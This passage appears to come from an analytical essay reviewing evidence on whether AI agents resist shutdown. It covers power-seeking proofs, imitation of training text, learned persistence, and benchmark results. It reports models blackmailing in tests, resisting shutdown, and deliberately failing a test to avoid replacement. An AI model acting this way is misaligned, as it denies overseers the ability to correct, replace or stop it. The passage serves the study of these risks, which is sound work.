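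The theorem is about optimal agents with random goals, and training produces neither. It also doesn't show that agents would harm people to stay on. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, brought training into the argument. They assume that an agent learns a goal at random from all those that fit its behaviour in training, and then faces a choice about shutdown in a situation it has never met. Their proof swaps the values of two states:

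1. Take a goal for which shutdown is the best choice. Say that shutdown is worth 20, and that another state, where the agent could stay forever, is worth 1 per step.
2. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the other state is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the agent shuts down.
3. Swap the two values. Shutdown is now worth 1 and staying is worth 200, so the agent avoids shutdown.
4. Neither state occurred in training, so both goals fit the training data equally well.

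If there are n such states to swap with, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is 90%. The proof depends on the agent never having been shut down in training.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to respect people's wishes will probably respect a request to shut down. The request also gives the model information, since people may have noticed that its work is about to cause harm.

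This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what language models will do, because they do generalise from related situations. But it doesn't settle which situations a model will draw on. A request to stop mid-task resembles both other instructions from the user and the obstacles that training has taught the agent to overcome.

### Imitating what people have written

A model may also imitate the text it was trained on. People write a great deal about wanting to survive, and many science fiction stories feature computers that refuse to be switched off.

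Kutasov and colleagues think this explains much of the harmful behaviour in their tests. They considered whether their training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether it had spread from other training, such as work on the model's capabilities. They concluded that it happened mainly because nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of chats without tools. When the model faced a dramatic situation as an agent, it reverted to how an AI would act judging by the text it was first trained on.

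Two results support this. The model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of tests, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Their argument that bad habits don't spread from other training is weaker. They point out that the models' behaviour continued to improve during reinforcement learning, but those runs used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so the results don't show how training on thousands of coding tasks with timeouts would have affected it.

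Older evidence also suggests that models can express a wish to survive without having lost rollouts to interruptions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. At the time, this training mostly used ratings of chat responses, which didn't involve a sandbox that could crash.

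The best objection is that a model may only be playing a role that the test scenario suggests. Many of these scenarios read like the start of a thriller, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not seen the blackmail from its experiment in actual use. That offers some reassurance about ordinary work, but less about a real shutdown that happens to be dramatic, where an agent playing a role could still do damage.

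### Learning to get round obstacles

Palisade Research's explanation of shutdown resistance is that models learn in training to get around obstacles. That learning doesn't require any interruptions either, because a model can learn persistence from a broken tool whether or not the failure ends the rollout.

Palisade's experiments are the main evidence for this claim, and the DeepMind team disputes what they show. The models were given conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and the team suspected that it was unclear to the models which took priority. With a warning to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of episodes. When the team specified that shutdown took priority and clarified how to comply, the figure rose to 100% of 1,000 episodes, and it stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini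 also complied every time under the clarified instructions, and all three models complied when the shutdown came after the task was finished.

Palisade's follow-up found that clear instructions helped most models but not all. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The most emphatic wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

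These results are strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive in the models the DeepMind team tested. They are much weaker evidence against a habit of finishing tasks, because such a habit would also fade once the instructions made shutdown part of the task.

In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter argues that reasoning from "I must finish this" to "I must not be stopped" is what makes instrumental convergence worrying, and expects it to strengthen with more training on long tasks. Explicit instructions can override this reasoning in one case, the commenter says, but nobody can list every case in advance. One of the researchers replies that avoiding a stop in order to finish the current task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation that comes from reinforcement learning, and that the experiment provides evidence only of the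 first.

The best objection to the obstacle explanation is that more training on tasks doesn't have to make agents more stubborn. GPT-6 Astra accepted blocked commands more readily than its predecessor, which suggests that developers can teach persistence and restraint together.

### Agents that protect themselves and agents that protect the task

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, and comes from a different group from the one behind *Maco-RL*. The researchers gave 15 models decisions about their own future, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand work to a replacement or report their own faults. A simulated person left the decision to the agent, and the researchers checked both what the agent wrote and what it did.

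The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the outcome the person needed didn't happen. The definition is broad enough to include handing a decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues count as delay, though they acknowledge that it can be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest self-preservation rates, at 61%, but it handed the decision back in 43% of those cases.

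Interruptions in training don't easily explain the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 64% and Gemini 4 Argon only 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, despite coming from the same developer as Haiku. Models from the same developer presumably train on similar infrastructure, with similar limits and crashes, so something else probably explains most of the gap.

Agents cited their own fate as a reason in 37% of the cases of self-preservation and the task in 30%. When the researchers changed the consequence from permanent deletion to a restricted mode, cases citing the agent's own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. When they made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell by roughly half and the others did not change.

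An agent that had learned from lost rollouts should care whether it can finish its task, since finishing determines its reward. It would have no obvious reason to treat deletion differently from restriction, because a crash ends a rollout without deleting the model. Self-protection that depends on the agent facing deletion therefore seems more likely to come from imitation or inference. Self-protection that depends on the task could come from lost rollouts, rewarded persistence or following the original instructions.

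Agents showed self-preservation most often when asked to give up access or computing power (69% of those episodes). Much of this reluctance seems to be about keeping what the job needs. In a related pair of scenarios about cutting costs, agents resisted at least as often when the cut would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). So the 69% rate may not be a sign that training on limits carries over, even though giving up access or computing power is the decision that most resembles a budget limit.

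Other comparisons do suggest a motive closer to self-protection. In one, agents deliberately failed a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it had no such consequence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly gives a model the same facts twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement, and checks whether its recommendation changes.

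*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence as weakly positive. Both studies made the threat to the model very prominent, so their results can't show whether self-preservation was a strategy for reaching goals or a reaction to the scenario.

### When agents have too little practice

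Some of this evidence suggests that self-protection comes from too little experience of being stopped. Thorstad rejects the main arguments that shutdown will be hard to achieve, but accepts that training may include few shutdown requests and that adding more could make models safer. An agent that has never practised handling such a request has to rely on habits from other tasks or on what it learned from text.

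The practice may not need to be realistic. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chats used to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The model improved faster on tests in which it acted as an agent, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

Crashes and timeouts don't provide this kind of practice, because nobody asks the agent to stop and it gets no reward for stopping well. OpenAI's training with a simulated user who edits the agent's files comes closer.
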